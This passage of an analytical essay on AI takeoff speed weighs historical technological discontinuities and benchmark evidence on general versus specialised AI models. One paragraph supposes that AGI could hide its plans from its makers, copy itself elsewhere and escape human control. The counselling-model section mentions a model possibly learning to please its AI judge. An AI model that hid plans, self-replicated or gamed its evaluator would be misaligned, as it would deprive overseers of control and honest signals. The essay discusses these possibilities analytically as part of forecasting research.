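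Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed about so much of the near future that they had trouble finding anything to bet on, though they later recorded different forecasts about AI in mathematics. Both saw a real disagreement about research spending. Christiano guessed that in 2021 the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected something more like trillions before takeoff. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" by his model.

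Events have favoured Christiano's side of this disagreement. Suppose that in 2021 someone who expected a sudden takeoff thought AI's yearly revenue just beforehand could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, a range of six factors of ten. Anthropic alone now earns at a rate of about $68 billion a year, almost four factors of ten above the bottom of that range. If the forecaster thought each factor of ten equally likely, they gave a nearly two-thirds chance to takeoff happening before revenue reached this level, and it has not happened. A believer in sudden takeoff can reply that today's language models are not an early form of AGI, so their revenue is not evidence either way. This reply is consistent, but it becomes less convincing as language models take over more kinds of work.

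### A search for jumps in the past

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it, and implicitly compared AI with competitive manufacturing industries. A fairer comparison would apply one method to many technologies, as AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) did over the following five years.

They gathered inventions that looked sudden, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each invention they chose a measure with historical data, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and worked out how fast it had been improving. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine takes it to 800, that gain of 200 is 100 years of progress in five years, which puts the machine 95 years ahead of schedule.

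The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, and 20 of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. They counted 88 such jumps, caused by 63 events. But many of these trends were so noisy or had so few data points that an apparent jump meant little. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large, meaning worth at least 100 years, and robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out from any reasonable continuation.

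| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,300 |
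| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

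Some of these jumps had little effect on the world. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, writes that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

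But some famous inventions caused no clear jump. American deaths from syphilis were already falling when penicillin arrived, and the drug did not cause a sudden drop. After the printing press was invented, western Europe's output of books began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, but this faster growth was clearer than any single jump in output.

The size of a jump can also depend heavily on how the researchers extended the earlier trend. They put the *Great Eastern* 400 years ahead of the trend by assuming that ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if other ships followed the same curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

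### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a rough upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The share is a poor guide to the chance of a jump in any particular period, because some of the trends covered thousands of years.

The study's figures lead to very different estimates of that chance. On average, a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would mean a 2% chance in the next twenty years. But 1.4% of all new data points were jumps of this kind, so a trend with fifty new data points would have about an even chance of containing one (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). AI developers set new records far more often than pyramid builders did. But when records come close together, each is less likely to be a jump, so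 an even chance is probably too high. Such jumps also accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

A takeoff would pack a great deal of progress into a few years, so the yearly figure is probably too low. AI Impacts had called the base rate "extremely low" in its review of progress around AGI, having verified around five jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress. After the larger search, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than expected, though still not that common.

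Only two of the trends were about AI. Neither contained a jump of ten years or more, and neither measured generality. One was the strength of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in a yearly image-recognition contest, where the 2012 winner, AlexNet, helped start the boom in deep learning. The contest had only two years of results before AlexNet, too few to infer much from the trend.

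Jumps were also more common in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. If AI is similar, we should expect more jumps on individual tests than in how useful AI is overall, which supports Christiano. A jump may also lead to faster progress afterwards. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and around the 1987 jump the rate increased to almost 6. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change came with a jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

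### How gradual progress caused sudden records

The 1919 flight shows how a threshold can turn gradual progress into a jump. The Wright Flyer's top speed of about 30 miles an hour roughly matched the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster nearly every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first plane to make the crossing nonstop was about four times as fast as the best liner. The airspeed record itself rose smoothly, with only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976, according to AI Impacts.

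An AI could take over an occupation in a similar way. Suppose a program gets faster at accounting every year but can't be trusted to notice fraud. A firm may keep its accountants until the program can reliably notice fraud too, and by then the program might do a week of a person's work in a minute.

Long-range missiles had an even sharper threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, whereas the fastest aeroplane in the same record had averaged 288 knots. But Grace points out that anyone who followed the speed of shorter-range rockets could have predicted the jump. Yudkowsky is therefore right that steady improvement can have sudden results, but people can sometimes predict them if they measure the underlying abilities and know roughly where the threshold is. AI developers don't know where the threshold for AGI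 is, whereas rocket engineers could calculate the speed they needed.

### Measures that start from zero

AI Impacts' study ignored first appearances, such as that of a new scooter. If AGI is a completely new kind of thing, its first appearance is the sort of jump the study ignored, so this rule might seem to assume the answer.

AI Impacts considers this objection under the name "starting high". New things often begin with large values on some measure. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a bird-sized one first. But few people care how wide aeroplanes are. If a new thing is important, it should also cause a jump in some older, broader measure of what people want.

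Nuclear weapons and the telegraph both pass this test, so the rule did not exclude the most dramatic cases in the study. The number of atomic bombs went from zero to one, as happens with any new invention, such as the scooter. The bomb was remarkable because it also broke a record for explosive power that went back about a thousand years. The telegraph broke a record for message speed that ships had held for centuries.

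The rule works less well for the dangers that Yudkowsky has in mind. AGI ought to affect an old measure such as profit if people sell its services. But no earlier technology could hide its plans from its makers or decide to copy itself elsewhere, so there is no long record of such abilities for AI to depart from. Leaving out measures that start from zero seems fair for predicting how useful AGI will be, but the historical record gives much less guidance about its ability to escape human control.

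### What nuclear weapons did and did not change

In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. According to Grace, the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful by 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. Earlier explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years, doubling about once every 500 years. The later gains can therefore be expressed as years of progress at that earlier rate.

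| Period | Increase in power per kilogram | Doublings | Years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 to 1945 | From 2 to 4,500 times TNT | 11.1 | 5,600 |
| 1945 to 1960 | From 4,500 to 5 million times TNT | 10.1 | 5,100 |

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and figures, and finds that the first jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress on the old trend. Other ways of extending that trend give more than 3,000 years. Grace attributes the jump to the new source of energy, not to critical mass.

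The second row of the table partly supports Christiano. The first nuclear bombs were about a thousand times weaker, for their weight, than those of 1960, so a much worse version did come first. But even those first bombs could destroy a city. Similarly, the first AGI could be much weaker than its successors and still far more capable than anything before it.

The cost of explosives shows no such jump. AI Impacts gathered figures, in 2014 dollars, for the cost of explosive power equal to a ton of TNT. TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920, and ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, cost about $5,600. An additional nuclear bomb in the mid-1940s cost about $16,800 per ton, or about $111,000 with a share of the Manhattan Project's cost included. By 2013 the United States was planning nuclear weapons at about $400 per ton, but that was nearly seventy years later.

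These figures are weak evidence. The price of an additional bomb comes partly from a story about the Nagasaki mission, in which the pilot told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the bomb casing. The explosive is also only part of the cost of an attack. If a bomber can carry ten tons, it takes 2,000 flights to match one nuclear bomb with the power of 20,000 tons of TNT.

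Still, cost might change more smoothly than power. AI Impacts argues that if a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets went faster than 500 metres a second, gun makers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would fire much faster bullets than earlier guns, but its high price would cancel out most of the gain for the buyer. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* adds that when people care a lot about a measure, they search hard for improvements and usually find many small ones.

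The first AGI might likewise cost so much to run that employers save little by using it, which would slow its spread through ordinary businesses. The high cost would be less reassuring to a rival government, since the first atomic bombs were also poor value per ton of explosive power, and the United States used two of them within months of building the first.

AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* offers another explanation, that people discovered nuclear weapons only after they were already worth building. A few years before the first bomb, even most physicists didn't think one was possible, so nobody had turned down a chance to build a weaker one. Once the United States realised a bomb was feasible, it spent the equivalent of about $23 billion to build one. People have been trying to build AGI since the 1950s, so a similarly late discovery would have to be of a new method rather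 than of the goal itself.

### Guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons

Earlier technologies suggest three main ways AI might progress. Guns improved steadily because many people worked on them and they were useful even before they worked well. The arquebus, a fifteenth-century gun, was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles followed. Progress sped up greatly during the Industrial Revolution. Each new part either worked or didn't, but there were so many parts that guns as a whole improved gradually. Breech-loading rifles seemed likely to have caused a jump in the rate of fire, but some rival guns fired about as fast.

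Powered flight came suddenly, partly because few people were working on it. The Wright brothers learned from earlier pioneers such as the glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, then made several advances within a few years, including a light engine, a method of control and a wind tunnel for testing wings. If hundreds of well-funded companies had been competing, someone would probably have made each advance earlier. Another reason was that there were few useful stages between a glider and a machine that could keep itself in the air.

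Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power because no practical source of energy lay between chemical explosives and nuclear ones. More money could have produced the bomb sooner, but it could not have provided an intermediate energy source.

Today's AI looks most like guns. Many companies compete to improve it and sell each version along the way. Like the arquebus, a language model is better than the old method in some respects and worse in others. It can draft a contract in seconds, but it may invent a court case, where a junior lawyer would have checked that the case existed. If AGI comes from further improvements to such models, Christiano's view is the natural one.

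AI as a whole can't repeat the history of flight, because far too many people are working on it, but a particular method might. *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, a more recent defence of fast takeoff, concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier. It lists exceptions including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and arguably nuclear chain reactions. Luggage makers, for example, had long had both wheels and a strong reason to please travellers. If nearly all the money in AI goes into one kind of model, a small team could be almost alone in trying another.

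Such a team would also have an advantage that the Wright brothers lacked. There were no airports or aircraft factories before there were aircraft, but AI companies have already built enormous data centres for today's models, and a better method could run on them soon after its discovery. A fast takeoff would follow only if the method worked well on those computers, did much more than existing models from the beginning, and was kept secret by its inventors for long enough. Each of these is possible, but the history of flight doesn't make any of them likely.

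Physicists could measure the gap in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions before anyone built a bomb. For AI to follow the nuclear pattern, intelligence would need a similar gap, but nobody has a comparable measurement for intelligence.

### How far an analogy should move a forecast

People who argue about analogies to AI often confuse whether a fact is true with whether it is relevant. The claim that nuclear weapons were a sudden advance is about as certain as any in the history of technology. But the physics of uranium would have been the same whether intelligence depended on one simple method or on thousands of tricks. The bomb is therefore evidence that large jumps sometimes happen, and one case among many for estimating how often, but it isn't evidence that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies.

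Human evolution is more relevant, because it concerns intelligence itself. We can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how much it should count. To use invented numbers, suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance of a large jump at AGI. The forecaster then considers the fact that a small change in ape brains led to a huge increase in ability, and thinks this fact would have a 60% chance of being true if AI is going to jump and a 40% chance if it isn't.

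Out of 1,000 possible worlds that match these numbers, AI jumps in 100, and the fact about apes holds in 60 of those. AI doesn't jump in the other 900, and the fact holds in 360 of them. So the fact holds in 420 worlds, and AI jumps in 60 of those, or 14%. It doesn't hold in the other 580, and AI jumps in 40 of those, or 7%.

If the forecaster is 90% sure of the fact after reading the research, the new estimate is a weighted average of these two results:

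0.9 × 14.3% + 0.1 × 6.9% = 13.5%

The analogy has raised the estimate from 10% to 13.5%. If more research on apes made the forecaster certain that the fact was true, the estimate would rise only to 14.3%. The fact's relevance matters much more. If the forecaster had thought the fact was 90% likely in worlds where AI jumps and 10% likely in the others, the estimate would have risen to 45%, even with the same doubt about whether the fact was true.

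This is why Christiano's objection to the ape comparison is good. He accepts the fact about apes but questions its relevance, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for technological ability. If he is right, the two percentages in the example should be close together, and the comparison should barely change the forecast. Yudkowsky thinks the percentages should be far apart.

A forecaster who collects several analogies must also check whether they are independent. Someone might add that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and that small differences between human brains seem to separate great physicists from everyone else. If each of these three facts were certain, and each were one and a half times as likely in worlds where AI jumps as in worlds where it doesn't, treating them as independent would raise the estimate from 10% to 27%. But all three concern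 the same family of brains, which evolved under similar pressures. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the estimate should rise only to 14%.

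## How far general systems outperform specialised ones

The effects of general intelligence are easier to study in AI than in human evolution, because researchers can't rerun evolution but can give general and specialised AI systems the same tasks and compare the results. The no-free-lunch theorem can't predict which kind of system will perform better on those tasks, because it averages performance over all possible problems, most of which never arise in practice.

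### What it means to be better

A general system can have an advantage in how well it does a particular task, how many tasks it covers, or how easily it can take on a new one. Suppose an insurance company has 50 kinds of office task, each with the same number of cases. It owns specialised programs for 20 of them, which get 90% of cases right. A general system gets 85% right on all 50. The specialised programs are more accurate on their 20 tasks, but they handle only 18 tasks' worth of cases correctly (20 × 0.9), while the general system handles 42.5 (50 × 0.85). If a new law then creates a 51st task, the general system may need only a page of instructions, while a specialised program may need thousands of past cases that don't exist yet.

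Most published comparisons measure only how well systems do a particular task, because that is easiest to test. To measure the advantage of breadth, researchers have to give one system many kinds of request and let it work out what each one calls for. The effort needed to extend a system to a new task depends on how much of its skill at old tasks carries over, so it matters whether AI's abilities improve together or separately.

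### Whether abilities rise together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability to explain it. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI models, often using principal component analysis, which replaces many scores with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between models as possible. The scores below are invented.

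| Model | Year of release | Maths | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 2023 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 2024 | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| D | 2025 | 85 | 75 | 80 |

If we knew only each model's average, we could guess both its scores to within 5 points. To measure how much of the variation the average accounts for, we square each score's distance from its test's mean, which is 50 for both tests. The eight squares add up to 4,200. If we guess each score from the model's average, each of the eight errors is 5 points, and their squares add up to 200. The average therefore accounts for 4,000 of the 4,200, or 95% of the variation. In this example, the average is the first principal component. The second is the difference between a model's two scores, which accounts for the other 5%.

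*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies this method to real benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Every benchmark with a large weight in that component, from graduate-level science questions to coding and competition maths, counted in the same direction.

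The second component was much weaker and barely stood out from what random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer, but bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. Many models had not been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled in the missing scores using those of similar models. This may make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

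The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same pattern. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, and estimates how hard each benchmark is from models tested on several of them. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder. Epoch can then place a model tested only on the harder benchmark on the same scale as one tested only on the easier benchmark, and so compare models released years apart.

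This calculation would give each model a single number even if AI had many unrelated abilities, so the index itself is not evidence of a single ability. Better evidence is that a model's number predicts its scores on the separate benchmarks well. Epoch AI also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a maths test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

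However, these correlations could arise without any general ability, because newer models are better at nearly everything. In the invented table, the average score rises by exactly 20 points a year. Models A and D are 5 points above this trend in maths and 5 below it in coding, while B and C are the reverse. Once we allow for release year, the models that are better at maths are always worse at coding, even though the raw scores rise together. Epoch AI warns about this effect because some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

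*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removes the time trend from real benchmark scores. Before this adjustment, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% in typical tests of people. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. After the trend was removed, the first component still accounted for 77%. With so few models, it would account for about 35% even if the five benchmarks were unrelated. Release dates therefore explain part of the pattern, but not most of it. Models of the same age also differ in size and cost, so some of the remaining pattern may exist only because bigger budgets improve scores on every benchmark.

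Krakauer thinks the general component has started to weaken as developers specialise. On a set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 64% among models released after September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, though this figure is based on only four models.

Krakauer also found that most benchmarks were negatively correlated after the general component was removed, and took this as a sign of underlying specialisation. But much of the negative correlation is an arithmetic result of removing that component. If a teacher subtracts each pupil's average from the pupil's marks in five subjects, every mark above zero has to be balanced by marks below it. That alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The benchmarks that were still positively correlated are more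 interesting. Models that were unusually good at hard maths were also unusually good at hard science questions, and skill at school arithmetic went with skill at coding.

The single scale works much less well when it includes people as well as AI models, because it can't place people above a model on one test and below that model on another. Most people solve nearly all the abstract visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern.

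An extended version of Epoch's index therefore has four scales: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. In the summer of 2026, the best models were ahead of every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. They were about level with skilled non-experts on agent tasks. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of the average person but behind experts.

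These positions are rough. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The calculation gave consistent scales only with extra assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a skilled non-expert at everything, and even then four out of ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently. The science scale also depends more on remembering facts from a whole field than on doing research. Still, the basic pattern suggests that the tasks that are easy for one AI model tend to be easy for others, and that they differ from the tasks that are easy for people. A single ability that explains the differences among models need not be the one that lets people build moon rockets.

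Epoch AI offers two explanations for why models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, the scores depend on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves it gets better results everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the scores depend on many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claude's scores as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths.

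If the deep explanation is right, as Yudkowsky would expect, next year's model should be better even at jobs nobody trained it to do. If the contingent explanation is right, which would support Hanson's view, somebody has to collect data and pay for training in each new area. Testing models on tasks very unlike their training could show which is right, but outsiders don't know what the training included.

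### Science, medicine and therapy

When researchers give general and specialised language models the same questions, the best general models usually score highest. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 general models and four science-specialised ones on 1,116 questions about real laboratory evidence, such as spectra and microscope images, from chemistry, biology and materials science. The general models averaged 37.3% and the specialised ones 25.0%. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, while the best specialised model scored 29.0%.

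Medicine has produced similar results. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), which covered 38 models, the general models consistently did better on clinical cases than the medical ones. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), Xue, Quadri and colleagues asked six models 12 questions about each of 20 patients' wounds. ChatGPT got 72.5% right and Claude 62.1%, while the best medical model, HuluMed, got 40%. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's general model Gemma, did worse than Gemma. Some of these gaps may be larger because hedged answers counted as wrong. Claude lost marks this way, and the larger MedGemma often failed to give a direct answer.

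*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) had six general models and six specialised counselling models counsel 100 simulated clients for 40 to 50 turns each, with another AI model as judge. All six general models ranked above all six counselling models. PsyLLM, a counselling model, scored higher for empathy than the overall winner, GPT-5.2 (139 against 131), but much lower for remembering what the client had told it (81 against 149) and for moving the conversation forward (73 against 191).

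These results don't show that specialising makes a model worse, because specialised models are often smaller or older than the general ones in these tests, and their developers usually have far less money. Han and colleagues tested four science models, all from one series, and acknowledge that differences in size and training could explain the gap. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* gives the same warning about its results, in which most medical models did no better than several general ones.

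A fairer test compares two models of the same size and design, as *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) did with Gemma and MedGemma. The models had to write the conclusions of 81 published medical reviews. A panel of AI judges, whose marks agreed well with those of human experts, scored each conclusion from 0 to 5. In one version of the test the models worked from memory, and in the other they could read summaries of the studies each review covered.

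| Model | From memory | With the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B (general) | 1.77 | 2.58 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 2.17 | 2.72 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 (general) | 2.90 | 3.16 |

Medical training added 0.40 points when the models worked from memory, but only 0.14 when they could read the summaries, which is less than the uncertainty in either score. Reading the summaries improved Gemma's score by 0.81, about twice as much as medical training did without them. Gemini Flash 2.5, one of Google's commercial models, did better from memory than MedGemma did with the summaries.

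Chen and colleagues found a larger benefit from specialised training. After further training in counselling, a small general model won 59.5% of comparisons with its earlier version and lost 26%. But the training rewarded the kinds of responses the AI judge had preferred in the tournament, so the model may have learned partly to match the judge's preferences. The model also became worse at handling crises, giving suggestions and keeping to professional ethics.

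Specialised training can improve a given model, but greater general capability often helps more, so a specialised model can easily lose its lead. In *GastroGPT*, experts rated a model for stomach and bowel medicine at 8.1 out of 10, ahead of an early Claude at 7.0 and GPT-4 at 5.2. Developers have since released several generations of better general models, and a small medical team may not be able to keep up with them.

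### Where specialised systems keep an advantage

Small specialised models do best at narrow, well-defined tasks. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma was better than nearly all the general models at choosing the exact disorder, but scored 81.7% on planning treatment, where the best general models reached about 96%.

Private data can matter more than model size. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion parameters that sorted patients' requests better than a general model with 7 billion. The small model was trained on the hospital's own records, including local rules about which words should send a request to which queue. The larger one was given no examples. A new employee with excellent medical knowledge would also make mistakes until someone explained the hospital's rules.

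General models, too, can sometimes do specialised work given only an explanation. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes how a method called Medprompt, using only instructions and worked examples, got a general model to match or beat medically trained ones on standard tests. Writing a prompt takes far less time and money than training a model, so Medprompt is some of the best evidence that general systems can take up a new field cheaply. However, a general model has usually already been trained on a great deal of medical text, so a task that depends on unpublished records would be a harder test.

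Specialised models can also be much cheaper to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the smallest version of MedGemma needed about a five-hundredth of the computing of the most expensive model in the comparison. MedGemma also beat some much larger general models at interpreting medical images. A clinic that needs to check a million X-rays may reasonably choose the cheaper specialised model even if a general one would be slightly more accurate.

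The products that doctors use have been harder to compare. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a dispute over a study in which Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on 500 benchmark questions and on 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. For the second set, other doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them.

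OpenEvidence, which says about 40% of physicians use its product, demanded a retraction. It objected that the general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training, and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stood by the study. The objection about training doesn't apply to the doctors' own questions, though doctors may have preferred the general models partly for their more fluent writing. A later study found that OpenEvidence performed better, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the doctors who rated the answers. Neither study measured patient outcomes.

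### One agent for every kind of request

A general system that does well on separate tests might do worse when it has to handle everything at once. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested ten models twice on the same search, coding, reasoning and software tool-use tasks. The first time, each model had only the tools suited to the type of task. The second time, it had the tools for every type and had to work out which ones it needed.

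All ten models did worse on average the second time. The loss ranged from 7% of the original score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5 fell from 60.9 to 47.1. Because each model was compared only with itself, differences in size or age can't explain these losses. They show that breadth lowers an agent's performance when it has many irrelevant tools to choose from.

But some scores rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one difficult search test went from 16.2 to 23.1. Some of the agents had found tools that were meant for other kinds of work but were better than a web search. One agent that needed details about an AI model looked them up in an online catalogue of models, while the search-only version had found just a brief description. A set of specialised agents would not have used the catalogue for this search unless someone had known to give it to the search agent.

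Losses of this size don't outweigh the advantage of covering more tasks. If the general system in the insurance company lost 31% of its performance, it would still correctly handle about 29 tasks' worth of cases, compared with 18 for the specialised programs. Li and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer agents may lose less.

### Proteins

Predicting how proteins fold seemed an ideal problem for specialised AI. AlphaFold 2 learned from known protein structures, and Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their example of a system that a general AI could not match with the same resources. Even OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, followed a project in which OpenAI trained a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro.

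GPT-6, a general model, designs proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program, had reported a success rate of 19%.

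The two rates are hard to compare because the experiments used partly different targets, and the choice of target matters a great deal. Of GPT-6.2's 35 successes, 18 were for one protein and only one was for another. Neither rate is the result of one system working alone. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised models supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and selected which designs to test. The developers of RFdiffusion also used separate programs for these steps, which makes the comparison fairer.

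In a second test, OpenAI's models rewrote the parts of existing antibodies that bind to the target. Of the 182 new sequences, 70% bound to it. This rate is much higher than in the first test, but the problem was also easier because the rest of the antibody already worked.

Computer tests gave mixed results. At building a protein around a given piece of structure, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion, which succeeded 27.8% of the time, while an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) also reports that GPT-6.2 scored 93% at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, compared with 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L, though the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks. OpenAI's models remained weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the problem AlphaFold was built to solve.

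Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore still right about protein folding. But their general argument looks weaker, because a model that also writes essays and software now matches or beats some specialised programs at protein design. GPT-6 has the advantage of being about three years newer than RFdiffusion, and it must have cost vastly more to train. But OpenAI had many other reasons to pay for that training, whereas protein design alone has to justify the cost of a specialised program.

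### Mathematics, robots and chess

In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved only geometry problems. A year later, general language models reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary English.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI reports that the same model also set records in science, and describes how it operates professional software for researchers.

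Some of the systems behind the new proofs of 2026 are harder to classify as general or specialised than others. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) describes a team of agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4, a general model, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

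OpenAI may have given its internal systems extra training in mathematics, so these two results are weaker evidence about general models than the Gemini result. The number of agents also matters, since 10,000 can try far more approaches than one. Even so, general language models have gone from well behind specialised provers to the centre of mathematical research in about two years. Computers can check answers in mathematics, which makes training easier there than in law or management.

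Robots are a harder test of how far skills carry over, because language models learn mostly from text and images. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had several of them control a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. That month, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a real humanoid running its robotics models had picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success.

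We can't compare 61% with 96%, because the robots and tasks were different. A factory would want the higher figure, and it might need a robot for only one job. But a model that can control a humanoid without being specialised for robotics would give engineers a useful starting point for new jobs. Google's robotics models also began from Gemini, so they are specialised versions of a general system.

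Chess is still the clearest case for specialised systems. Stockfish, a free chess program, can beat any human while running on a laptop. It examines millions of positions a second, while a language model that reasons in words would need an enormous amount of computing to examine even a small fraction of them. General knowledge adds little in chess because the rules never change and the program doesn't have to understand vague requests.

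Generality has helped even in chess, though more in the learning method than in the finished player. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish after learning by the same method it used for Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each finished system played only one. Stockfish's developers later added a neural network of their own.

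### When a general system uses specialised tools

A general system doesn't have to play chess well if it can run Stockfish. Narayanan and Kapoor's imagined version of o3 beats everyone by downloading a chess program. Such a system plays chess no better than Stockfish, but it can also explain the game to a beginner, write a report on a tournament and do the organiser's accounts.

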